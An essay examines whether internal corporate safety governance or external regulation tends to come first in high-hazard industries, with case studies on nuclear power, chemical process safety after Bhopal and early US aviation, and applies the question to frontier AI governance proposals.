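# How Internal Corporate Governance and External Regulation Shape Each Other in High-Hazard Technologies

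## What internal governance and external regulation are, and what it means for one to come first

Companies that run nuclear power stations, refineries, chemical works and aircraft factories handle hazards that can kill people well beyond the site. Most have their own safety rules, and most also answer to a public regulator. Internal governance means the boards, committees, rules, controls, audits and reporting lines that a firm uses to manage its own safety. External regulation means rules that a public authority makes or backs, with inspections and penalties that the firm cannot waive. Industry self-regulation lies between the two, with competing firms jointly setting rules and checks and applying them to one another.

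Internal governance and external regulation affect each other. A legislature may copy what careful firms already do, and a firm may set up a safety committee only because a regulator expects one. People disagree about which usually comes first, and the question now matters in practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and governments have to decide how much to base regulation on these frameworks.

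### The parts of internal governance

Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which publishes governance codes for companies, defines corporate governance as the system by which a board directs and controls its company. One part of that system is the board's safety committee, a few directors who examine hazards more closely than the full board has time to. *Corporate Governance for Safety* (Shaw, 2024) reports that most nuclear companies in Britain have one. Shaw is an inspector at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In his experience, the committee works best when all its members are independent non-executive directors, who hold no management post in the company.

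Below the board there is usually a safety function, a department that sets safety standards and watches whether the operating side keeps to them. Its rank matters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people, BP put safety and operational risk under a member of its most senior executive team. The example comes from OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), a guide for senior leaders from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. (Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as opposed to slips and falls.)

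Internal audit checks whether the controls exist and work. Auditors need to be able to report to the board without going through the managers whose work they check. *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), research by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives an example. A British multinational energy company audited process safety through the same system as its financial risks, under an audit committee that reported directly to the board, but nobody evaluated whether the arrangement worked.

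Stop-work authority is the right to halt an operation without asking permission first. ONR applies the idea to whole companies. A licensee, the company that holds a nuclear site licence, must be able to shut down without asking its parent company. The right is easy to grant on paper but harder to honour when someone uses it. OECD asks executives to imagine that an operator has shut down a plant with high running costs, and to consider what their first reaction would be.

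The rest of the OECD guide groups a leader's duties under leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence, and action. Among other things, it recommends naming a board member for process safety, putting the subject on the agenda of every board meeting, and designing pay schemes that do not encourage production at the expense of safety. Leaders may delegate tasks, but they remain responsible and accountable. The guide ends with a questionnaire on which leaders score themselves 1 for a yes they can easily demonstrate, 2 for uncertainty, and 3 for a gap. They are to answer it themselves before raising the gaps with their staff. No outsider checks the scores, so if a board gives itself all 1s, probably no one will question them until something goes wrong.

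ONR commissioned Health and Safety Executive research on whether good governance makes a plant safer. A literature search found seven relevant papers, but none answered the question directly, so the researchers started from ten disasters and compared each with the Wates Principles, a code of good governance for large private companies in Britain. They kept finding the same failings. Boards did not understand their main hazards, dismissed bad news or punished the people who brought it, and relied on contractors who had a financial reason to please them. After the accident, it was hard to find anyone at the top who was clearly accountable. The researchers concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to accidents, but that nobody has yet shown that good governance prevents them.

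Even the first half of that conclusion rests on a narrow set of cases. Every case in the sample ended in disaster, so the study cannot show how many boards with the same failings never have an accident. The researchers suspect there are many, since firms without accidents escape outside investigation. Four of the ten cases involved public bodies (two space shuttle losses and two English hospital trusts), and two of the other six involved BP. Shaw believes good governance helps to secure good safety outcomes, but he offers this as his own opinion.

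### Rules from outside the firm

Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that the chemical industry began in Canada in 1985, is an example of industry self-regulation. Such schemes have limited legal force. According to the OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025), private standards often bind nobody unless legislation refers to them, or bind only the members of the organisation that issued them. Contracts can give them some force when a customer makes a standard a condition of purchase and audits the supplier, although a customer who wants the goods badly enough can overlook the condition.

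Britain's nuclear law is an example of external regulation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a company can hold a nuclear site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must attach conditions to it. If someone breaches a condition, that person and the licensee both commit an offence. Licence Condition 36 requires the licensee to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. ONR applies this condition to the board, so replacing a director is a matter for nuclear safety law. Shaw reports that inspectors give advice more often than they take enforcement action, but the company knows that enforcement can follow the advice.

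Law of this kind still leaves much to the firm. ONR expects the licensee to make adequate arrangements and then judges them, but it does not prescribe who should sit on a board. More generally, safety law is often management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its hazards and to write and follow its own safety plan. Something like it is at least two centuries old. In 1807 about 17 tons of gunpowder exploded in the Dutch city of Leiden and killed 151 people. An imperial decree then required hazardous works to have a licence and, as OECD recounts, let some stay inside a city if the owner could show they were safe.

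### Three meanings of "first"

Saying that internal governance or external regulation came first can mean three things: that one existed before the other, that one supplied the other's content, or that one prevails when they conflict. Showing that one of these is true does not show that the others are.

Dates are the easiest to find and probably the least informative. Firms sometimes adopt a voluntary scheme to delay, weaken or replace a law, which is called pre-emption by self-regulation. The scheme then has the earlier date, even though firms adopted it in response to the prospect of the law. Content is harder to trace because it requires comparing the texts. When a legislature turns an existing company or industry practice into law, this is called codification. Authority depends on who can overrule whom, and the side that acted first or wrote the rules does not necessarily have it.

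ONR's guidance on corporate governance shows that what comes first in content may not come first in time or authority. The Financial Reporting Council published the Wates Principles in 2018 for private companies in general. In 2023 ONR issued guidance to help its inspectors judge the boards of nuclear companies, and arranged it under the six Wates headings: purpose and leadership, board composition, director responsibilities, opportunity and risk, remuneration, and stakeholder relationships. The general company code therefore came first in content, and the nuclear regulator borrowed from it. The order in time depends on which public document the code is compared with, since it came after the 1965 statute but before the guidance. Regulation clearly comes first in authority. ONR lets each licensee choose its governance code, but a licensee that followed the Wates Principles to the letter while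 breaching a licence condition would still commit an offence.

### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

Much of the evidence on how firms and governments respond to one another comes from the aftermath of two accidents. On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, though instruments indicated that it had closed, and cooling water escaped as steam. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another vessel. This misled them, and they switched off the vibrating coolant pumps and cut back the emergency water. The core overheated and partly melted. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission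 (NRC), the releases had no detectable health effects, and the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the usual background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries and a cost of US$973m (a 2012 figure). The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for stricter public standards and for the industry to set and police its own, arguing that merely meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety. In response, the NRC tightened its rules and inspections, and the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another.

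In 1984, a storage tank at Union Carbide India Limited's plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, with deadly results. The accident led to changes well beyond India. The OECD credits it with prompting the Risk Management Program rule in the United States, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates accident prevention at chemical sites. In Europe, it led to a broader Seveso Directive, the law on major industrial hazards that the European Economic Community had passed in 1982 after a chemical release at Seveso, Italy. The amended directive covered more types of installation and lowered the thresholds for some substances. Canada responded with measures that stopped short of regulation. In all three places, the new demands fell on companies that had played no part in the accident.

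### Who gains from a safety control

That last point affects who will pay for safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that one firm in an industry of ten could install a control that costs 10m a year and cuts its yearly probability of a major accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the firm 200m, each of its nine competitors 100m through lost customers and new rules, and society as a whole, including the ten firms, 3,000m. The control's expected yearly gain is one per cent of the loss, whether that loss is counted for the firm, the industry or society.

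| Whose losses count | Loss from one accident | Yearly gain from the control | Worth 10m a year? | Worth 20m a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 200m | 2m | No | No |
| All ten firms | 1,100m | 11m | Yes | No |
| Society, firms included | 3,000m | 30m | Yes | Yes |

On its own, the firm would decline the control because it would spend 10m to save 2m. It could reach that decision even with an excellent board and honest auditors. An industry body that added up the losses of all ten firms would want the control, but only by a small margin. If the control cost 20m a year, the industry body would reject it too, and only the public would still have a reason to insist on it.

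The industry's interest in the control is also sensitive to how much each competitor stands to lose. If that were 85m instead of 100m, the yearly gain to the ten firms would fall to about 9.7m, and the body would no longer want the control even at 10m. Some competitors might profit when a rival's plant closes. If the body does want the control, the firm may still not adopt it, because complying would leave it 8m a year worse off. With losses of 100m each, the nine others gain 9m between them, so they have a reason to press the firm to comply, or even pay it to, if they can agree among themselves and can tell whether the control is in place.

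A public regulator can close the 8m gap with a penalty. If inspectors find a missing control every time, a fine a little above 8m a year is enough. If they find it one time in four, the firm's average penalty is only a quarter of the fine, so the fine has to reach 32m (32m × ¼ = 8m). At one time in ten, it has to reach 80m. For the control that costs 20m, where the firm's gap is 18m, a one-in-four chance of detection requires a fine of 72m. The OECD likewise says that enforcement should ensure that companies gain no economic advantage from non-compliance. These figures assume that the firm considers only its average costs and can afford the fine. Larger fines are much less of a deterrent to a firm that would go bankrupt before paying them.

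In practice, regulators work with rougher numbers. When the EPA revised its Risk Management Program in 2024, it estimated that the new rule would cost $256.9m or $296.9m a year, depending on the discount rate, and that reported accidents from 2016 to 2020 had cost about $540m a year. On those figures, the rule would have to prevent roughly half of the accident losses to pay for itself. The EPA had no dollar estimate for several other benefits, including preventing a major catastrophe, the benefit that matters most in high-hazard industries.

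### Four questions for every case

Industries are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: what triggered the change, who wrote the rule, who sees the evidence, and who can impose a sanction.

OECD names the recurrence of serious accidents as the main driver of new chemical safety rules, and it lists more than a dozen accidents with the laws that followed. Listing only accidents that led to laws makes accidents look more influential than they are. OECD itself adds that many major accidents led to no new law, citing the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen workers and led to investigations but no specific legislation. An accident may also speed up a change already under way. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC expanded its programme of inspectors who live near the plants, but the programme had been authorised in 1977.

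A guide published by a public body may be written partly by people from industry. Of the thirteen experts who prepared the OECD guide for boards, three worked for public authorities. The others came from companies such as DuPont and Shell, from trade associations and from professional bodies. This doesn't discredit the guide, since these people knew the plants, but it does affect whether its contents should be counted as the public's demands on industry or as industry's advice to itself.

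Evidence about a control may stay inside the firm or reach an outsider. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the firm nor the regulator. Under delegation, a regulator authorises the firm's own employees to make findings on the regulator's behalf. After studying ten disasters, the Health and Safety Executive researchers doubted checks that depend on the firm and wanted more outside scrutiny. They thought that even non-executive directors may not be independent enough. But an outside auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has some of the same reasons to please it as the contractors in those disasters.

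A sanction is a consequence for breaking a rule, such as a fine, loss of membership or an order to shut down. Accountability in the full sense is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can obtain the evidence, judge the decision and impose a sanction. A chief executive owes this duty to a board that can dismiss them, but a board that scores its own answers to the OECD questionnaire owes it to nobody, at least for that exercise.

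## The view that firms' own arrangements come first and become the law

On one view, safety rules usually start in firms and later become law. Companies work out how to control a new hazard because they handle it, and legislators later make the better companies' methods compulsory for everyone. In a talk transcribed as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued for this order in AI. She called states "ill-equipped to lead in the formative stages" and thought the companies building the technology were better placed.

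Her main reasons are expertise and speed. Governing an uncertain technology well requires some idea of where it is going, and its developers learn this first. A government without this knowledge tends to clamp down too early out of fear, or to do too little too late. Statutes also date quickly because they are written as if the technology won't change. Companies can adapt their rules as new information arises, and large companies already work across borders, where a national regulator has no power.

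Leung assumed that companies pursue profit, and argued that this can lead them to act responsibly. Badly designed regulation is expensive, so a company has a reason to do in advance what a government would otherwise make it do. Customers and employees can punish a company that offends them, and every company needs working markets and a stable society. She accepted that these incentives are not enough, since companies cannot pass laws, their interests can diverge from the public's, and outsiders often have to monitor compliance. She wanted a regime that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

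The argument from expertise is stronger than the argument from incentives. A firm can know exactly what a safety control would do and still decline to pay for it, as in the earlier invented example. A firm that acts early to prevent regulation is also already responding to public authority.

In the online discussion of Leung's talk, one reader objected that she had made a straw man of regulation. The reader said governments can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, or let firms do as they like provided they can show that their precautions are adequate. Governments can also make senior people legally responsible. The reader cited Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, as a good example. This objection answers much of the argument from speed, because a duty to make adequate arrangements does not go out of date when the technology changes. It is a weaker reply to the argument from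 expertise, because someone at the regulator still has to judge what is adequate.

Two or three years later, someone asked what people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought. Markus, another participant in the discussion, gave his own view. He had become more doubtful that states were ill-equipped and companies best placed, because people understood AI policy better and the European Commission had proposed a comprehensive law. But he still thought companies were probably best placed to help develop standards that might later inform legislation.

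### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to use the companies' knowledge without waiting for them to lead. Lawmakers would start by requiring developers of frontier AI to follow high-level principles, such as that their systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how each developer complied, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. As practice matured, the law would probably move towards specific rules, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol.

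The reason for the sequence is that principles and rules have different weaknesses. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what the law requires, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain of their obligations. Schuett and colleagues allow that some requirements could be specific from the start, and that others could become more specific at different times.

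Schuett and colleagues explicitly assumed, as Leung did, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. But they also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they wanted a binding duty and close oversight from the beginning. The proposal also relies heavily on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practice than at writing detailed rules. A regulator that knows too little to judge may simply accept whatever the company presents. Schuett and colleagues conceded that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

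### Private practice that governments took up

Leung's example of codification is DNA order screening. Companies that make DNA to order began checking for customers who might want to do harm, and a couple of years later screening became US policy. Loke found in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that governments usually step in after such efforts. For instance, after biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA at the 1975 Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health made their recommendations a condition of funding.

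Loke's account of DNA screening is less flattering to the companies than Leung's. Large pharmaceutical customers had pressed the DNA makers to screen, and new laws after the 2001 anthrax attacks suggested that more regulation might follow. The government's own document was weaker than either of the two private standards. Loke also found that such efforts are rare. A search produced twenty leads but only six cases worth studying, and Loke called the ratings used to select them highly subjective.

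Loke shortlisted the Air Commerce Act as a case but dropped it for lack of information. The survey misdates the Act to 1962; President Calvin Coolidge signed it on 20 May 1926. There is enough information about it to test the view.

### Insurers, pilots and the Air Commerce Act

In the early 1920s, no federal agency regulated civil flying in the United States. Insurers had to rely on what pilots told them, and some pilots exaggerated their hours or left out their accidents. *Safety Takes Flight*, a company history from the safety-testing company Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), reports that in July 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association resolved to use UL to inspect aircraft and set manufacturing standards. From July 1921, the association's members agreed to insure an aircraft against fire, theft or collision only if UL had registered it. That August, UL published *Rules of the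 Air*, by its own account the first set of rules for civilian aircraft in the country.

To register with UL, pilots had to give their full flying history, pass a medical examination and name two referees in the industry, to whom UL wrote. Registration lasted twelve months, and UL suspended it immediately after a crash. For an airworthiness certificate, a UL engineer inspected the aircraft, filled in a 17-page report and watched a test flight from the ground.

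These were serious checks, but few people submitted to them. Between 1921 and 1925 UL registered 47 of the country's estimated 1,200 civil pilots. It registered 44 aircraft and certified only 11 as airworthy, although the head of the scheme had hired 33 inspectors around the country. The only sanction was loss of insurance, which did little to deter people willing to fly without it.

According to UL, it was becoming clear by 1923 that the industry needed the government to build airways and airports and to make traffic laws consistent and enforceable across the country. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grew out of the office set up to administer the 1926 act, says Coolidge signed the act at the urging of industry leaders. They believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* adds that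 many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, and that businesses with an interest in air transport pushed for safety standards.

Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce had to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The first chapter of the US Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1926) deals with licensing aircraft and quotes the act's instruction to register them. Registers, pilot licences and airworthiness certificates had all existed in private form, so the firms' arrangements came first. It is less certain that they also supplied the content of the law. Similar certificates do not prove that anyone copied UL's, and UL may itself have been following others, since its marks for American-owned aircraft that could fly internationally began with the letter N, which would have been of little use abroad unless other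 countries recognised it.

### Chemical plants after Bhopal

The origins of US process safety law are better documented. Much of the record is in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the final rule in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, explains how it decided each point. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, OSHA inspected American users of the gas released there and found that its standards did not specifically cover large accidental releases. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began a programme of special inspections at chemical plants.

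Industry groups were also working on process safety. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up a centre for it in 1985, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote a report on it for its members. The industry's Responsible Care code dates from the same period. In December 1988 Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, published recommendations for managing hazardous processes. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, issued Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards*. OSHA proposed its own standard on 17 July 1990 and published the final version on 24 February 1992.

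These dates favour the view, and so does the origin of the texts. *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* (Ozog and Stickles, 1991) traced both API's practice and OSHA's proposal to the ORC report. But the central idea had passed from OSHA to ORC, the industry's consultants, before it returned in OSHA's proposal. OSHA had concluded from its special inspections that detailed specifications would freeze technology, and that standards should address how a company manages its whole process. ORC quoted the findings from those inspections to support its own approach.

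Nine elements appear in API's practice, OSHA's proposal and the final standard: safety information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, equipment integrity, review before start-up, management of change, incident investigation and emergency response. Congress also included all nine when it ordered OSHA in November 1990 to issue a standard. The texts differ on other elements.

| Element | API practice, January 1990 | OSHA proposal, July 1990 | Congress's list, November 1990 | Final standard, February 1992 |
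|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine common elements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audits | Every 3–5 years | Every 3 years | Not listed | Yes |
| Safe work practices | Several, including crane work | Permits for hot work only | Not listed | Permits for hot work, and safe practices for jobs such as opening pipes and entering confined spaces |
| Contractors | Not specifically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting employees | Not an element | Not an element | Yes | Yes |
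| Trade secrets | Not an element | Not an element | Not listed | Yes |

Hot work is work, such as welding, that could ignite something. When OSHA made its proposal, its existing rules already covered most of API's other safe work practices, though the crane rule addressed the safety of the crane, not the danger of damaging a pipe full of hazardous material.

In places OSHA copied industry's wording as well as its headings. It adopted language from API's practice on what to do when a plant has lost its original technical records, and took most of its definition of a catastrophic release from ORC. It also made substantive changes that companies requested. Chevron and Mobil worried that a mandatory "consequence analysis" could mean elaborate modelling, so OSHA required only a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on employees.

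API lost several other arguments. Its practice covered flammable substances only where a credible accident could release more than five tons of vapour. OSHA thought this threshold too hard to determine and instead covered any process with 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas, with some exemptions. It also refused to exempt natural gas plants. API wanted seven years to complete the first hazard analyses. OSHA allowed five, partly because it took companies' voluntary work on API's practice as evidence that they could meet a tighter deadline.

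OSHA codified industry's written advice more than its habits. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported in 1990 that many of the proposed practices were already in effect at many plants. But Ozog and Stickles, consultants who helped refineries adopt API's practice, found that companies commonly reviewed the safety of new projects but rarely did regular hazard reviews of existing plants or refresher training. Both accounts may be right, since a plant can follow many of the practices and still lack some of the most important ones.

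Congress limited how much OSHA could leave to firms. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990 gave OSHA a year to issue a standard and listed fourteen elements it had to contain. The White House budget office suggested letting firms use their hazard analyses to decide which of the other requirements they needed. OSHA replied that Congress had not allowed it that flexibility. But Congress acted four months after OSHA had published its proposal, so Congress's mandate explains the standard's legal force better than its origin. Audits and hot-work permits were in the proposal and stayed in the final standard even though Congress had not listed them.

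### Why firms wanted the law, and what happened to the level

Firms asked for a law even though they had their own arrangements, which needs explaining if those arrangements worked well. In aviation, firms wanted things that no insurer could provide, such as airways and nationwide traffic rules, and the private checks reached few pilots. Chemical companies probably asked partly because they wanted their competitors to have to do the same work as they did. BP estimated that its Marcus Hook refinery would need more than 50,000 hours of work to start complying with API's practice, and a further 22,700 to maintain the programme. Upjohn, a drug company, told OSHA that it was pleased the rule would require "all employers" to act.

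Large firms may also have expected to bear the rule's cost more easily than small ones. OSHA estimated that, if companies could pass none of the cost on to customers, the rule would reduce profits by an average of 1.1 per cent at large establishments and 3.2 per cent at small ones. When a trade association for speciality chemical makers asked for a separate rule for plants that work in batches, the Chemical Manufacturers Association opposed any exemption. Its reason may have been safety rather than a wish to burden smaller rivals, since a quantity of a chemical that is dangerous at a large plant is also dangerous at a small one. OSHA expected small establishments to account for 21 per cent of the deaths avoided but only about 10 per cent of the costs.

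The companies' support at the hearings is also limited evidence that they wanted a standard. The hearings began on 27 November 1990, twelve days after the amendments became law, so a standard was coming whatever the companies said. The companies could still influence its form, and many praised OSHA for setting goals instead of detailed specifications. The aviation leaders asked for a law before one existed, which is better evidence that they wanted it.

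Codification could also fix safety at whatever level firms found convenient, though OSHA did not quite do that in 1992. It covered more plants than API had, added duties towards contractors and employees, and set a tighter deadline. Keeping the standard current has been the greater problem. netzero2050, in the newsletter *Update to OSHA's PSM Regulation*, counted only a few minor revisions in thirty years.

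Some parts of the standard can improve without a revision. OSHA had proposed permitting six methods of hazard analysis, but Exxon and others warned that this would keep a young field from developing, so the final standard allows any appropriate method. The list of covered toxic and reactive chemicals is much less flexible. OSHA had proposed adding toxic chemicals automatically by formula, but dropped the idea after wide opposition, partly because the formula relied on data from a private body. Adding a chemical therefore requires a new rulemaking with public notice and comment. The budget office had suggested that the whole standard expire after five years unless accidents fell significantly. OSHA refused, reasoning that the standard would take five years to come fully into effect and could be amended later.

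## The view that public law comes first and creates internal governance

The opposing view is that firms build serious safety functions when a law, the prospect of lawsuits or a credible threat of regulation forces them to. Its supporters could point out that private checks on American flying in the early 1920s reached few pilots because they were voluntary, and that chemical companies rarely reviewed the hazards of existing plants before OSHA required it. A voluntary scheme may even do harm if it persuades legislators not to regulate an industry.

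### Ferretti and Strine on why government should lead

Ferretti, in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, argues that where AI lacks adequate regulation, a firm's ethical priority is to help governments write it rather than to regulate itself. He starts from the philosophers John Rawls and Samuel Scheffler's idea that because people in a free society disagree about values, public institutions take charge of justice, while individuals and businesses pursue their own aims within the rules.

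He gives three reasons for putting government in charge: it can settle disputed questions democratically, make everyone comply, and gather information and coordinate many firms at once. Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, his own summary of the article, illustrates the first reason with Facebook's automated removal of posts. Removing material that is not widely thought harmful could restrict free speech, so perhaps the company should not choose the principles alone. He accepts self-regulation only as a second best, when a firm cannot get better public rules.

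Ferretti says that governments are the best instruments "in principle (if not yet in practice)". His argument is about who ought to have authority, so it could be right even if actual regulators did the job badly. Firms would still influence the content of the law, since he wants them to give lawmakers information that lawmakers lack. The alternative is to rely on self-regulation, but according to *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, the many non-binding AI ethics codes that organisations have adopted so far seem not to have improved practice.

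In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), a former Chief Justice of Delaware, argues from experience with earlier products, including tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim. Companies pay out profits for years, and shareholders keep them even if the company never compensates for the damage its products caused. He compares competition to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players foul by the second half to survive. A careful board therefore needs rules that bind its rivals too.

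For AI, Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes without the victim having to prove carelessness. Later, the law might allow a defence if the company could show with reliable evidence that its system was safer than human decision-making alone. If a subsidiary could not pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to a company that could, and in the last resort to individual investors. Directors would then have a strong reason to find out how their systems work. Strine suggests, for instance, that they set up a committee for the company's main business risks instead of leaving all of those risks to the audit committee.

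Strine's examples also show that having a law is not enough. A federal agency had approved the prescription opioids, and smokers had been suing tobacco companies for decades. He attributes this to companies spending money to influence the rules. He would require a super-majority of shareholders to approve any plan for political spending, but the politicians who would have to pass that requirement often receive the money.

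### Nuclear power, where the licence came before the industry

American civil nuclear power is a good test because no private industry existed before the law allowed one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a virtual monopoly on the technology and set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. A second Act, in 1954, let companies own and operate reactors under licence from the AEC. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mostly to officials' fear that the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, but they often criticise the AEC.

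A company needed two approvals from the AEC to build and run a nuclear plant. It received a construction permit if the AEC accepted its safety analysis, and an operating licence once the finished plant met the AEC's requirements. The AEC also wrote rules on radiation protection and operator qualifications. Benson (2022) explains in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that companies' safety reports described the plant, set out a quality assurance plan and proposed operating limits. The AEC therefore made much of a plant's internal governance a condition of letting it run.

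The content of the rules was less clearly public in origin. In 1934 a committee representing professional societies and makers of X-ray equipment had recommended the first numerical limit on radiation doses in the United States. A later expert body, the National Committee on Radiation Protection, revised the limits. The National Committee had no legal authority, but the AEC codified its figures in regulations that took effect in 1957, even though the industry being regulated owed its existence to a statute.

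The AEC also relied heavily on the companies' engineering. Reactor technology was too new for universal standards, so the agency's staff judged each application separately, using information from the applicant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, also reviewed each proposal. The companies designed the plants, and the AEC and the committee mostly judged whether the companies' analysis was credible.

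### The Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60m, more than any other American industry could get, but companies feared that a serious accident would cost far more. In 1957 a General Electric executive told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his company would stop building a power station in Illinois unless the government helped. That August Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500m of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560m. Walker and Wellock say that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500m figure "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque.

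If an accident had caused $2 billion of damage, insurers and the government would have paid $560 million, leaving the victims to bear $1.44 billion unless Congress voted more. The companies took liability seriously enough that they were prepared to stop building over it. But the threat led them to seek protection from lawsuits, and once they had it, liability gave them less reason to spend on safety. The risk of losing an expensive reactor still gave them some reason. Strine's proposals for AI would do the opposite of what Congress did for nuclear power.

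Threats worked better in a later dispute over the hot water that power stations discharged into rivers and lakes. Utilities resisted paying for cooling equipment, and the AEC said it had no legal power to require it. Yet by 1971 most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included cooling systems. Congress had passed legislation by then, but Walker and Wellock think lawsuits, delays and lost public esteem mattered more, because they had become harder to bear than the cost of the equipment.

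### A regulator that promoted the industry

The 1954 Act required the AEC to both encourage and regulate nuclear power. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that this "great benefit to mankind" would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the usual light-water reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts concluded that there was not enough information to be sure it could operate there without danger to the public.

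In June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC was still considering the application. In August it voted three to one to grant a permit, adding the word "conditional" to show that the company still had to resolve the safety questions. The AEC also refused to give the experts' safety report to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, which counts against Ferretti's expectation that governments will be more transparent and accountable than firms.

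Congress responded with reforms that Anderson attached to the Price-Anderson bill. These gave the expert committee a statutory basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

As reactor orders rose, the AEC's caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. Designs were reaching 1,000 megawatts, but operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the results did not prove that emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC at first withheld the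 results even from the Joint Committee, and it rushed out interim criteria. Public hearings on the issue took 135 days and led to small but important changes.

In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had wrongly relied on other agencies to assess the environmental effects of nuclear plants. That October the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry groups not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Critics had long objected to the AEC both promoting and regulating nuclear power, but President Nixon requested a new agency partly to speed up licensing during the energy crisis.

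Benson used the incident reports that 115 reactors filed between 1984 and 2020 to test whether reactors that faced stricter licensing operated more safely. An operating-licence review that took 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports a month. Reviews averaged 21 months for licences granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications made after it. He estimates that this difference is associated with 42 per cent fewer reports.

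He does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Neither the length of the construction-permit review nor the number of amendments to the safety reports showed a similar relationship, which counts against the idea that closer scrutiny made the difference. A typical reactor filed about 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, so much of the improvement came after licensing.

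Separating regulation from promotion did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The law had required each company to analyse its own plant. After the accident, the companies set up a body that had learning from one another's failures as a main task.

### The right-to-know law of 1986

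Chemicals offer a different test, because the companies and many of their safety practices existed long before the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Congress passed the law in October 1986, nearly two years after the Bhopal disaster. It required manufacturing plants above certain thresholds to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, but it did not limit the releases. It also required the EPA to publish the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

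It did create some internal duties. Plants holding large enough quantities of extremely hazardous substances had to name an emergency coordinator to work with a local planning committee. A senior official had to certify that each report was accurate and complete. But a plant without measurements could submit reasonable estimates, so the published figures depended partly on the firm's own methods.

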